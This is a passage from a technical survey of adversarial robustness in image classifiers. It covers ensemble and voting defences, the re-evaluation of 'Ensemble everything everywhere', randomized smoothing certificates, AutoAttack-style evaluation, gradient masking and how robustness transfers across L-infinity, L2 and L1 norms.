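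### Ensembles that failed a second test

Combining several weak defences doesn't reliably produce a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied two defences whose parts were designed to work together and a third that combined three independent defences. An adaptive attacker could fool all three combinations, and each of their parts, with small changes to the input.

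Later designs tried to make the members more different from one another. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports these results for three of them on CIFAR-10:

| Ensemble | Originally reported accuracy | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% at 0.031 | under 5% at 0.031 |
| Diversity training | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |

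In the design with error-correcting codes, each network answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the system picks the class whose expected answers best match the networks' answers. It had kept nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which clearly indicated a faulty attack, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image uniformly grey. A numerically unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials had caused the fault. Removing it and using a better loss reduced accuracy to below 20%, and targeting each wrong class in turn from several random starts reduced it to below 5%.

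Diversity training adds a loss term that encourages differences between the ensemble members' predictions for the incorrect classes. The original attacks stopped too soon, after ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. An attack that starts from a distant misclassified image and works back towards the clean one succeeded on the remaining images. The original evaluation used many attacks, but several were near-copies of PGD and failed for the same reason.

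EMPIR takes a vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Running 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities broke it, even though averaging doesn't exactly match voting.

Ensembles over transformed copies of the image don't provide the expected robustness either, according to tests with adaptive attacks in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020). *CARE* (2024) reviews ensemble defences, finds the evidence mixed, and calls it unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust.

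### A vote among robust models

Ensembles do better when every member is already robust. Devvrit and colleagues combined three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with standard PGD and the others with two variants, TRADES and MART. At a perturbation budget of about 8/255, summing the networks' logits gave a robust accuracy of 51.9%, lower than TRADES or MART alone. On adversarial images crafted against this sum, the TRADES and MART networks still scored 65.5% and 66.8%, but the PGD network scored 48.8% and was often wrong with enough confidence to outweigh the other two.

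For example, suppose three models give the correct class and a wrong class the logits (2, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 9). The logits total 4 for the correct class and 11 for the wrong one, so summing them picks the wrong class. A majority vote picks the correct class because two of the three models predict it.

A vote creates a problem for the evaluator, because it has no useful gradient. A tiny change to the image usually leaves all the votes as they were. One answer is to attack the summed logits and hope that the images also fool the vote. Devvrit and colleagues developed a better method, which repeats these steps:

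1. Check whether the majority is already wrong, and stop if it is.
2. Among the models that are still right, pick the one with the lowest probability for the correct class.
3. Take a small step against that model, then return to the first step.

With AutoAttack as the underlying method, the three-way vote kept 65.22% accuracy when the attack targeted the summed logits but only 57.32% when it targeted the weakest remaining model. An evaluator who used only the first attack would have overstated robust accuracy by about eight points.

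That still leaves a gain of about 2.5 points over the best single member, at 54.86%. Three TRADES networks that differed only in their starting weights reached 54.9% together, compared with 54.08% for one alone, so the benefit came mostly from using different training methods. A defender could save the model from each round of Lin and colleagues' retraining loop and combine the models' predictions by vote, but this would probably gain little because the models would share a design and most of their training data.

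The best of the 35 possible trios from a pool of seven networks reached 59.84%, while its strongest member alone scored 57.6%. Voting added 2.2 points but tripled the computation for each prediction. A stronger attack might reduce that gain.

### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made a more ambitious claim in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They reported that, without adversarial training, their method reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, against AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. With light adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best published models by 5 and 9 points.

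Their classifier receives copies of the image at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts and changes of colour and contrast. It makes predictions from several of the network's intermediate layers as well as the last one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had observed that an attack that makes the final layer see a car often leaves the earlier layers still seeing a dog. They combine these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop any single predictor from dominating:

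1. Subtract each predictor's highest logit from all its logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining value among the predictors.
3. For each class, take the median or a fixed rank, such as the third-highest value.

With the logits (2, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 9), the first step gives (0, −1), (0, −1) and (−9, 0). The second step changes nothing. The medians are 0 and −1, so the ensemble predicts the correct class.

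But the median for each class comes from one predictor, and which one it is can change as the attack proceeds. The gradient therefore ignores most of the ensemble and can become useless after a small step. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found exactly this kind of gradient masking. They trained models with the released code and made adversarial images on a version that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then tested those images on the full defence. Each row below adds to the attack in the row before it, starting with PGD:

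| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with a second one reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. These figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so each has a sampling error of about three points, far less than the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10. The re-test does not cover the larger models and adversarially trained versions with the highest claimed results, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

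A simple test could have shown earlier that the evaluation was weak. Zhang and colleagues replaced the final layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one for only 60% of the images.

The attackers also made a mistake in the first version of the reply. Their attack had several stages, and each measured its budget from the output of the one before, so the final changes were up to ten times larger than allowed. Fort found the error, and the table above shows the corrected results. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished adversarial images and checking them with a separate program, which is an easy precaution for any evaluation.

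### Randomized smoothing

With enough noisy copies, a defender can prove something about the answer instead of waiting for the next attack. Let f be a classifier and z Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g(x) returns the class that f gives most often to x + z. If f returns class A with a probability p above one half, then no change to x with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

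can change the answer of g. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved this result, and the argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the attacker moves the image by δ. This makes the noisy image x + z more likely than before by a factor of exp((2z·δ − ‖δ‖₂²)/(2σ²)), where z·δ is the sum of the products of their entries. Points further along the direction of δ gain, and points in the opposite direction lose.
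2. All we know about f is that it returns A on a set of points with total probability p. The attacker gains most if that set consists of the points that lose most, which are all those with z·δ below some threshold. The worst possible boundary is therefore flat and at right angles to δ.
3. Along the direction of δ, the noise is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. A flat boundary that leaves a probability of p on A's side must lie at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x.
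4. If the attacker moves the image a distance r towards this boundary, the probability of A becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). It stays above one half as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The same formula gave only a rough estimate of the distance to an error for a single prediction, but it gives a guaranteed minimum for the vote over noisy copies, because a flat boundary is the worst case for that vote.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the defender has to estimate it by sampling. If all n noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25, this gives:

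| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

With fewer than ten copies, the bound stays below one half, so it gives no guarantee at this confidence level. Lin and colleagues' two-pass check therefore can't certify anything. But certifying 10,000 test images with 100,000 copies each takes a billion forward passes.

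Within the radius, the guarantee covers every attack, including those that don't use gradients and those by an attacker who knows about the noise. It ensures only that the label will not change, so a wrong label can also be certified. An evaluator should count an image as robust only if its label is certified and correct. The certificate applies to the vote, not to a single prediction by f.

The guarantee also applies to the L2 norm and gives little protection under an L-infinity limit. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.58 covers every change of up to 0.58/√3072 per pixel value, or about 2.7/255. Covering changes of up to 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, the defender would need about four trillion noisy copies, all classified the same way. If the defender raised σ to 1 instead, f would have to classify about 96% of the copies correctly, with the noise's standard deviation equal to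 the whole brightness range.

Smoothing gives a clear reason to train with Gaussian noise, because the network has to recognise noisy images to get a high p. The defender trains with roughly the same σ that the system will use at test time.

Salman and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training. For each training image, their attack looks for the change δ within an L2 budget that maximises

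−log( (1/m) · Σᵢ p(y | x + δ + zᵢ) )

where p(y | ·) is the network's probability for the correct class. The network then trains on the noisy copies x + δ + zᵢ. On ImageNet, this raised the share of images with a correct, certified label from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5, and from 12% to 20% at a radius of 3. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 3 moves each value by only about 2/255.

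Like Lin and colleagues, Salman and colleagues combine adversarial images, Gaussian noise and several predictions. But Salman and colleagues' training attack targets the average prediction over noisy copies, which closely approximates the vote their system uses at test time. Lin and colleagues' stored images target a single noise-free prediction, so their retraining does not directly train the model against attacks that pass the agreement check.

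## Measuring robustness across a set of attacks

A system that combines retraining, noise and several predictions can fail through any of its parts, so an evaluator has to test them together. A sound test has six steps:

1. Fix the norm and the budget.
2. Attack the finished model, not an earlier version of it.
3. Run each attack until more steps change nothing.
4. Count an image as safe only if it survives every attack.
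5. Attack the complete defence, including any noise, voting and rejection rule.
6. Plot accuracy against the budget.

### Settling the claim and running the attacks

The norm and budget come first because they determine which results would refute the defender's claim. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also require attackers to stay within the stated limits, so an L-infinity attack does not refute a claim about robustness to L2 changes.

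The attacker should know how the whole defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a value secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Fresh noise for each image meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the model's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the actual output with the expected one.

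In a retraining loop, the evaluator has to attack the finished model, which is the one from the last round. If the defender later changes the noise level or the rejection rule, the evaluator has to attack the new version too. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, compare this final attack to measuring a model's accuracy on test data.

To check that an attack has run long enough, the evaluator can double the number of steps and see whether it fools the model on more images. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while gradient-free attacks may need over 100,000 queries. They also recommend trying at least ten random starting points.

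However, a result that holds when the steps are doubled can still overstate robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports running a version of PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different fixed step sizes. The loss tended to level off below the value reached with a variable step size, so more steps would have changed little even though a better attack existed. The evaluator should therefore vary the step size and the loss function as well.

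### Counting image by image

Suppose an evaluator runs four attacks on the same ten images, with the same norm and budget. A cross marks an image that the attack breaks:

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 90% |
| B | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
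| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
| All four | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 40% |

The model's average accuracy over the attacks is 82.5%, but it classifies only four of the ten images correctly under every attack. A white-box attacker can try every attack on a private copy of the model and submit whichever image works, so the relevant figure is the worst-case accuracy of 40%.

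Many papers report only the accuracy under each separate attack, but these figures still put limits on the worst case. Let a₁, …, aₖ be the accuracies under k attacks, and let W be the worst-case accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all of them. W cannot be higher than the smallest aᵢ, because every image counted in W is also counted in each aᵢ.

For the lower limit, note that attack i breaks a share 1 − aᵢ of the images. The total share of broken images is largest when no two attacks break the same image, and it then equals the sum of the separate shares. Therefore

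W ≥ 1 − Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ) = Σᵢ aᵢ − (k − 1)

In percentages, the lower limit is the sum of the accuracies minus (k − 1) × 100%, or zero if that is negative. For the table, W is at least 330% − 300% = 30% and at most 80%. The range is 80% to 95% when all four accuracies are 95%, but widens to 0% to 75% when all four are 75%.

Clean accuracy can narrow the range. An image that the model misclassifies without any attack counts as broken under every attack, so the attacks' failures overlap on those images. If c is the clean accuracy, the same argument gives W ≥ Σᵢ aᵢ − (k − 1) · c. With 85% clean accuracy and 70% accuracy under each of four attacks, the lower limit rises from zero to 25%.

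Carlini and colleagues observe that the lowest accuracy under any single attack is often very close to the worst-case accuracy, because a strong attack also breaks most of the images that weaker ones break. This doesn't help if every attack tested is weak. Both limits hold only when all the attacks use the same model, images, norm and budget, so they do not apply to a table that mixes L2 and L-infinity attacks.

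### Attacking the complete defence

An attack on the complete defence must account for every step between the input image and the final answer. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes an iterative process for designing such attacks. The attacker reads the defence's paper and source code for reasons it might still fail, writes a loss that gradient descent can reduce, chooses a method for reducing it, and then repeats the process using what the attempt revealed.

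If a defense adds random noise, the attack needs to average the gradient over many draws, as with the agreement check. Some defenses include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. For these, Athalye and colleagues use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the prediction exactly but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps, but it usually still causes a wrong prediction.

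When such an attack fails, the evaluator needs to know whether the defence worked or the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness to a single draw. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate fall. The same attack should also succeed on a similar model without the defence.

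### Plotting accuracy against the budget

The curve of accuracy against budget should start at the clean accuracy, never rise, and eventually reach zero. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run. With a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator can use binary search to estimate the smallest successful budget for each image.

An accurate classifier cannot reach some points on the curve. Carlini and colleagues report that on MNIST, the median L2 distance between a digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. An attacker with a budget of 9 can therefore turn more than half of the digits into real examples of another digit, so a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that budget would indicate a faulty attack.

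### How a test set can mislead

A test with a well-designed attack can still overstate robustness if the test images are unsuitable or the scoring is wrong. The simplest mistake is to report accuracy on clean images as robustness. Athalye and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that classified 95% of clean images correctly and was protected by a defence called PixelDefend. Under attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, its accuracy was 9%.

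Testing with stored adversarial images made against an older model is another common problem, and it can make a defense look resistant to strong attacks. In *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019) blurred images with several kinds of filter before passing them to an ImageNet network. They used stored images from attacks on the network without the filter. As the number of PGD steps rose from 1 to 100, accuracy with the filter first fell and then recovered, probably because the attack ignored the filter and the extra steps tailored the images to the unfiltered network.

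Saving the images can also weaken an attack, because common image formats round the pixel values. Rounding may undo a change that ends only just past the boundary, so Tang and colleagues stored images from such attacks as unrounded numbers.

An easy dataset such as MNIST can also inflate the result. When a defender claimed robustness on MNIST and another dataset, Athalye and colleagues tested only the larger one. Comparisons between defences should use the same dataset.

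A large number of test images does not prevent biased selection. Tang and colleagues showed this by deliberately choosing subsets of more than 20,000 adversarial images on which a particular filter scored 100%. They chose the images that the filtered system had classified correctly with the highest confidence. The anisotropic diffusion filter scored 100% on the subset chosen for it, where the two other filters scored 88.51% and 93.79%, but it scored 72.2% on the full set.

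That full set contained only the 39,156 images that the undefended network classified correctly. Many papers report accuracy this way. Counting the rest of the 50,000 validation images as errors would lower the 72.2% accuracy to about 57%. Comparing figures between papers therefore requires checking which images each paper includes.

Small samples leave a wide margin of error. If 98 of 100 randomly chosen images survive an attack, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range estimate for a proportion, runs from about 93% to 99.4%, so the failure rate could be as high as 7% or as low as 0.6%. With 980 of 1,000 images, the interval narrows to between 96.9% and 98.7%. The interval accounts only for the random choice of images, so a stronger attack could still bring the true survival rate below it.

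A results table should list rejected images in a separate column. Suppose that out of 100 attacked images, a system labels 40 correctly, rejects 50 and labels 10 wrongly. Its accuracy is 90% if rejections count as correct and 40% if only correct labels count. Either measure could be useful, depending on what happens to rejected images, but a system that rejects everything would score 100% on the first. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy on clean images against the rejection threshold, to show how much the detector reduces accuracy in normal use.

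### Gradient masking and its signs

Gradient masking can invalidate this procedure. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masking that resulted from their design. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

The masking had three main causes. Some defences included steps that had no gradient, or an incorrect one because of numerical errors. Others relied on randomness. A third group ran such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrank towards zero or grew extremely large.

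Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than its iterated form, although the iterated attack searches the same region more thoroughly.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker could run the black-box attack too.
- An attack with no limit on the budget fails on some images, although it could replace them with images of another class.
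- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A much larger budget does not increase the success rate.

One defence, thermometer encoding, showed the second sign in its designers' own results. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 against a white-box attack its designers wrote for it. Attack images made on a separate, adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%, so the white-box attack had failed to find some of the defence's errors.

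Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to get a useful gradient through the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%. Adding the encoding had made the model less robust, probably because the model was trained on images from the weak attack.

Comparing averages can hide such a problem, so Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image. Very few images should withstand a gradient-based attack but fail under a gradient-free one. They also warn that an ineffective defence could pass every check on their list. Random defences are a particular concern because gradient-free attacks work poorly against randomness. If noise defeats both kinds of attack, their results will agree and the comparison will not reveal the fault.

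Informative gradients do not make a model robust either. Two of the defences did not rely on masking. One, the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. The other, cascade adversarial training, resembles the retraining loop. It makes adversarial images on a first model with a many-step attack, then adds them to the training set of a second model. At a budget of 0.015, the second model's accuracy was only 16%, against more than 70% for standard adversarial training. This result is discouraging for stored images, but it does not isolate their effect, because the only other attacks the second model trained on were one-step attacks.

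### AutoAttack, RobustBench and AttackBench

Because so many evaluations failed through poor settings, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a different loss, run against nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also run against nine wrong classes.
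- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries per image and uses no gradients.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set points during the run, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the previous check. This lets it explore the permitted region with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

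The second loss deals with the problem of very large logits. With Z(1) ≥ Z(2) ≥ Z(3) as the three highest logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

DLR = −( Z_y − max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( Z(1) − Z(3) )

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this value unchanged, whereas similar scaling made the cross-entropy gradient vanish in the two-pixel example. Croce and Hein found the same vanishing gradient in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. PGD worked much better once they divided the logits by a constant.

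Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than adapting the step size did. Across 43 models, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with DLR loss. In a test of more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

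RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also shows the best known accuracy for each model, which is the figure to use if a later attack has improved on AutoAttack. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but notes that it lists no ordinary models for comparison. The most recent robust models have come closer to ordinary ones in clean accuracy, but the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

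A second benchmark, *AttackBench* (2024), compares the attacks themselves. It tested more than 100 implementations in over 800 configurations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and very few beat all their competitors. Bugs kept many attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all. An evaluation should therefore name the software and version as well as the attack, since two implementations of DeepFool may give different results.

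### When a standard set is not enough

AutoAttack assumes that the model stays fixed while the attack runs. DENT, a defence from 2021, breaks this assumption. For each batch of test images, it starts from the same trained network and adjusts a few parameters to make the network's predictions on that batch more certain. DENT's designers reported that it raised the accuracy of leading adversarially trained models under AutoAttack by more than 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

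Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, designed an attack that accounts for the adjustment. The attacker can simulate DENT but cannot see the final model in advance, because the model depends on the images submitted. The attack therefore searches for images that fool a range of models DENT might produce from similar batches. Under this attack, DENT's gain over adversarial training alone fell below 3 points. When the attacker could also choose the order in which images arrived, the researchers broke DENT completely.

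In the same study, however, Chen and colleagues significantly improved robustness to every attack they tried by adversarially retraining the model on each new batch of test images, with fresh randomness that the attacker cannot see. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, finish retraining before the system receives any test images.

A standard attack can also miss weaknesses in a fixed model. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu tested seven published defences that had appeared highly robust to PGD. They trained a small classifier on the output of an intermediate layer of the network and ran PGD against that classifier instead of the network's final output. The resulting images also fooled the full network, and accuracy fell sharply. Adding more attacks that use only the final output might not have revealed this weakness.

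### Attack sets for a whole curve

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues proposed replacing AutoAttack's single budget with the whole curve of accuracy against budget. They assembled sets of minimum-norm attacks for four norms: L2, L-infinity, L0 (the number of changed values) and L1 (the sum of the sizes of the changes).

Their method starts with a pool of attacks, including a new minimum-norm version of APGD. For each test image, they record the size of the smallest change, across all attacks in the pool, that makes the model misclassify it. These sizes give a curve they call the attack frontier, which shows the lowest accuracy to which the pool can reduce the model at each perturbation budget.

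They score attacks with an index from AttackBench that compares areas under the curves. An attack scores 100% if its curve matches the frontier. For example, suppose the smallest known changes for two images are 0.2 and 0.4, and an attack finds changes of 0.3 and 0.4. Up to a budget of 0.4, the area above the frontier is 0.1 and the area above the attack's curve is 0.05, so the attack scores 0.05/0.1, or 50%.

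A program builds each set step by step. At each step, it adds a new attack or extends one already in the set, choosing the option that improves the average score most per additional query. Each forward or backward pass counts as one query. The program stops at a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

Scionis and colleagues used 17 defended models to build the sets and held out 13 others for testing, with 1,000 images per model and norm. AutoAttack has no L0 version in this comparison. For the other norms, the table shows on how many of the 13 held-out models the largest set did at least as well as AutoAttack:

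| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the standard budget | Average accuracy at the standard budget, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The clearest improvement is in L2, where the new set of attacks lowered one ImageNet model's accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L-infinity at the usual perturbation budget, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger on average.

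The comparison over the whole curve may favour the new sets. AutoAttack gives accuracy at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve falls below these lines, they overstate accuracy and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

Their results also show that a model's rank can depend on the budget. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and another kept 58.9%, but the second was more robust at larger budgets. Across all L2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. Only one pair of models switched order only above the standard L-infinity budget, which suggests that most L-infinity changes occur at smaller budgets.

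Defenders can use the smaller sets to save computation. More queries can only lower a model's measured curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established defence's curve after 12,000, they can reject the new one without running the longer test. If the curves are close or cross, they can extend the same run.

All the attacks in the pool use the model's gradients, so Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the sets do not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients or include steps with no gradient.

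## Checking whether robustness carries from one norm to another

Two of Lin and colleagues' four attacks, FGSM and PGD, usually use the L-infinity norm, and the other two, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, usually use the L2 norm. A claim to withstand all four therefore covers two different sets of images. How far robustness carries from one set to the other depends partly on geometry and partly on what the network has learned.

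### The geometry of the budgets

Mathematicians call the set of changes within a budget a ball, whatever its shape. For an image of two pixel values, the L2 ball is a disc and the L-infinity ball is a square. The L1 ball, which limits the sum of the sizes of the changes, is a square standing on one corner. With thousands of pixel values, these shapes overlap much less than they do in two dimensions.

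Take an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST. Changing a single pixel by slightly more than 0.3 already leaves the ball, so the largest L2 ball that fits inside it has a radius of only 0.3. But at the corners, where all 784 values change by 0.3, the L2 length is 0.3 × 28, or 8.4. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives an even wider range relative to the budget:

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Largest L2 ball inside | L2 distance to the corners | Common L2 test budget |
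|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 1.5 or 2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 0.5 |

Even a CIFAR-10 model with perfect L-infinity robustness at 8/255 is guaranteed to resist L2 changes only up to 8/255, about a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget of 0.5. In the other direction, perfect L2 robustness at 0.5 guarantees L-infinity robustness only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255.

The L2 and L-infinity budgets allow different attacks. With an L2 budget of 2 on MNIST, an attacker can turn four black pixels white, which would exceed an L-infinity budget of 0.3. With the L-infinity budget, the attacker can spread a faint grey pattern over the whole image, whose L2 norm is more than four times the L2 budget.

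Some robustness can still carry over from one norm to another, as in a linear model. If the score is s and the weights are w, the L2 distance to an error is s/‖w‖₂ and the L-infinity distance is s/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Training against L-infinity attacks keeps ‖w‖₁ small. This also limits ‖w‖₂, which is never larger than ‖w‖₁, but by how much depends on how many pixel values the model uses. If the L-infinity distance on CIFAR-10 is exactly 8/255, a model that uses one pixel value has an L2 distance of 0.031, and a model that uses all 3,072 equally has one of 1.74. A model that spreads its weight evenly needs to use about 254 values to reach an L2 distance of 0.5.

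### Little transfer on MNIST

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues report that their adversarially trained MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks. They had trained it with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, took the published network and attacked it in three norms, using many attacks in each and keeping the best result for every image. They did the same with an ordinary network and with one that rounds every pixel to black or white:

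| Network | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, with rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained (L-infinity) | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |

L-infinity adversarial training modestly improved robustness to L2 attacks but reduced robustness to L0 attacks, which limit the number of changed pixels. Fooling the adversarially trained network took a median of four changed pixels per image, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

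The network with rounding shows how a defence can work in one norm and do nothing in another. A black pixel has to rise by 0.5 before it rounds to white, so an attacker limited to 0.3 per pixel can flip hardly any. But an L2 limit of 1.5 allows nine such flips, since 9 × 0.5² = 1.5².

The 35% accuracy in L2 is for all the attacks combined, and most of them left accuracy much higher on their own. DeepFool left the adversarially trained network with 91% accuracy, and the L2 version of BIM left it with 88%. The Boundary Attack lowered accuracy to 37%. It uses only the model's answers, not its gradients. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it closer to the original while keeping the answer wrong.

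Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found the same pattern in their own MNIST network, which they trained against L-infinity attacks. At an L2 budget of 2, its accuracy was 78.1% under PGD and 78.4% under Carlini-Wagner, but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack. An evaluator who tested such a network with only the two L2 attacks on Lin and colleagues' list could wrongly conclude that its robustness had carried over.

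Tramèr and Boneh traced the failure to the network's first layer, which had learned filters of the form

ReLU(α · (x − 0.3)),  with α > 0

Such a filter outputs zero until the pixel value exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot activate the filter on them. An L2 attacker can, by raising a few pixels well above 0.3. But the filter's gradient is zero at a black pixel, so it does not indicate which pixels to raise. This is gradient masking, although nobody designed it into the model and PGD works normally in the norm used for training.

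### More transfer on photographs

Natural photographs have fewer pure black and white pixels, so this kind of threshold helps less. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD in one norm at a time and tested each in three norms, with both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. The last column is worst-case accuracy over all the attacks:

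| Training norm | Clean | L-infinity, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |

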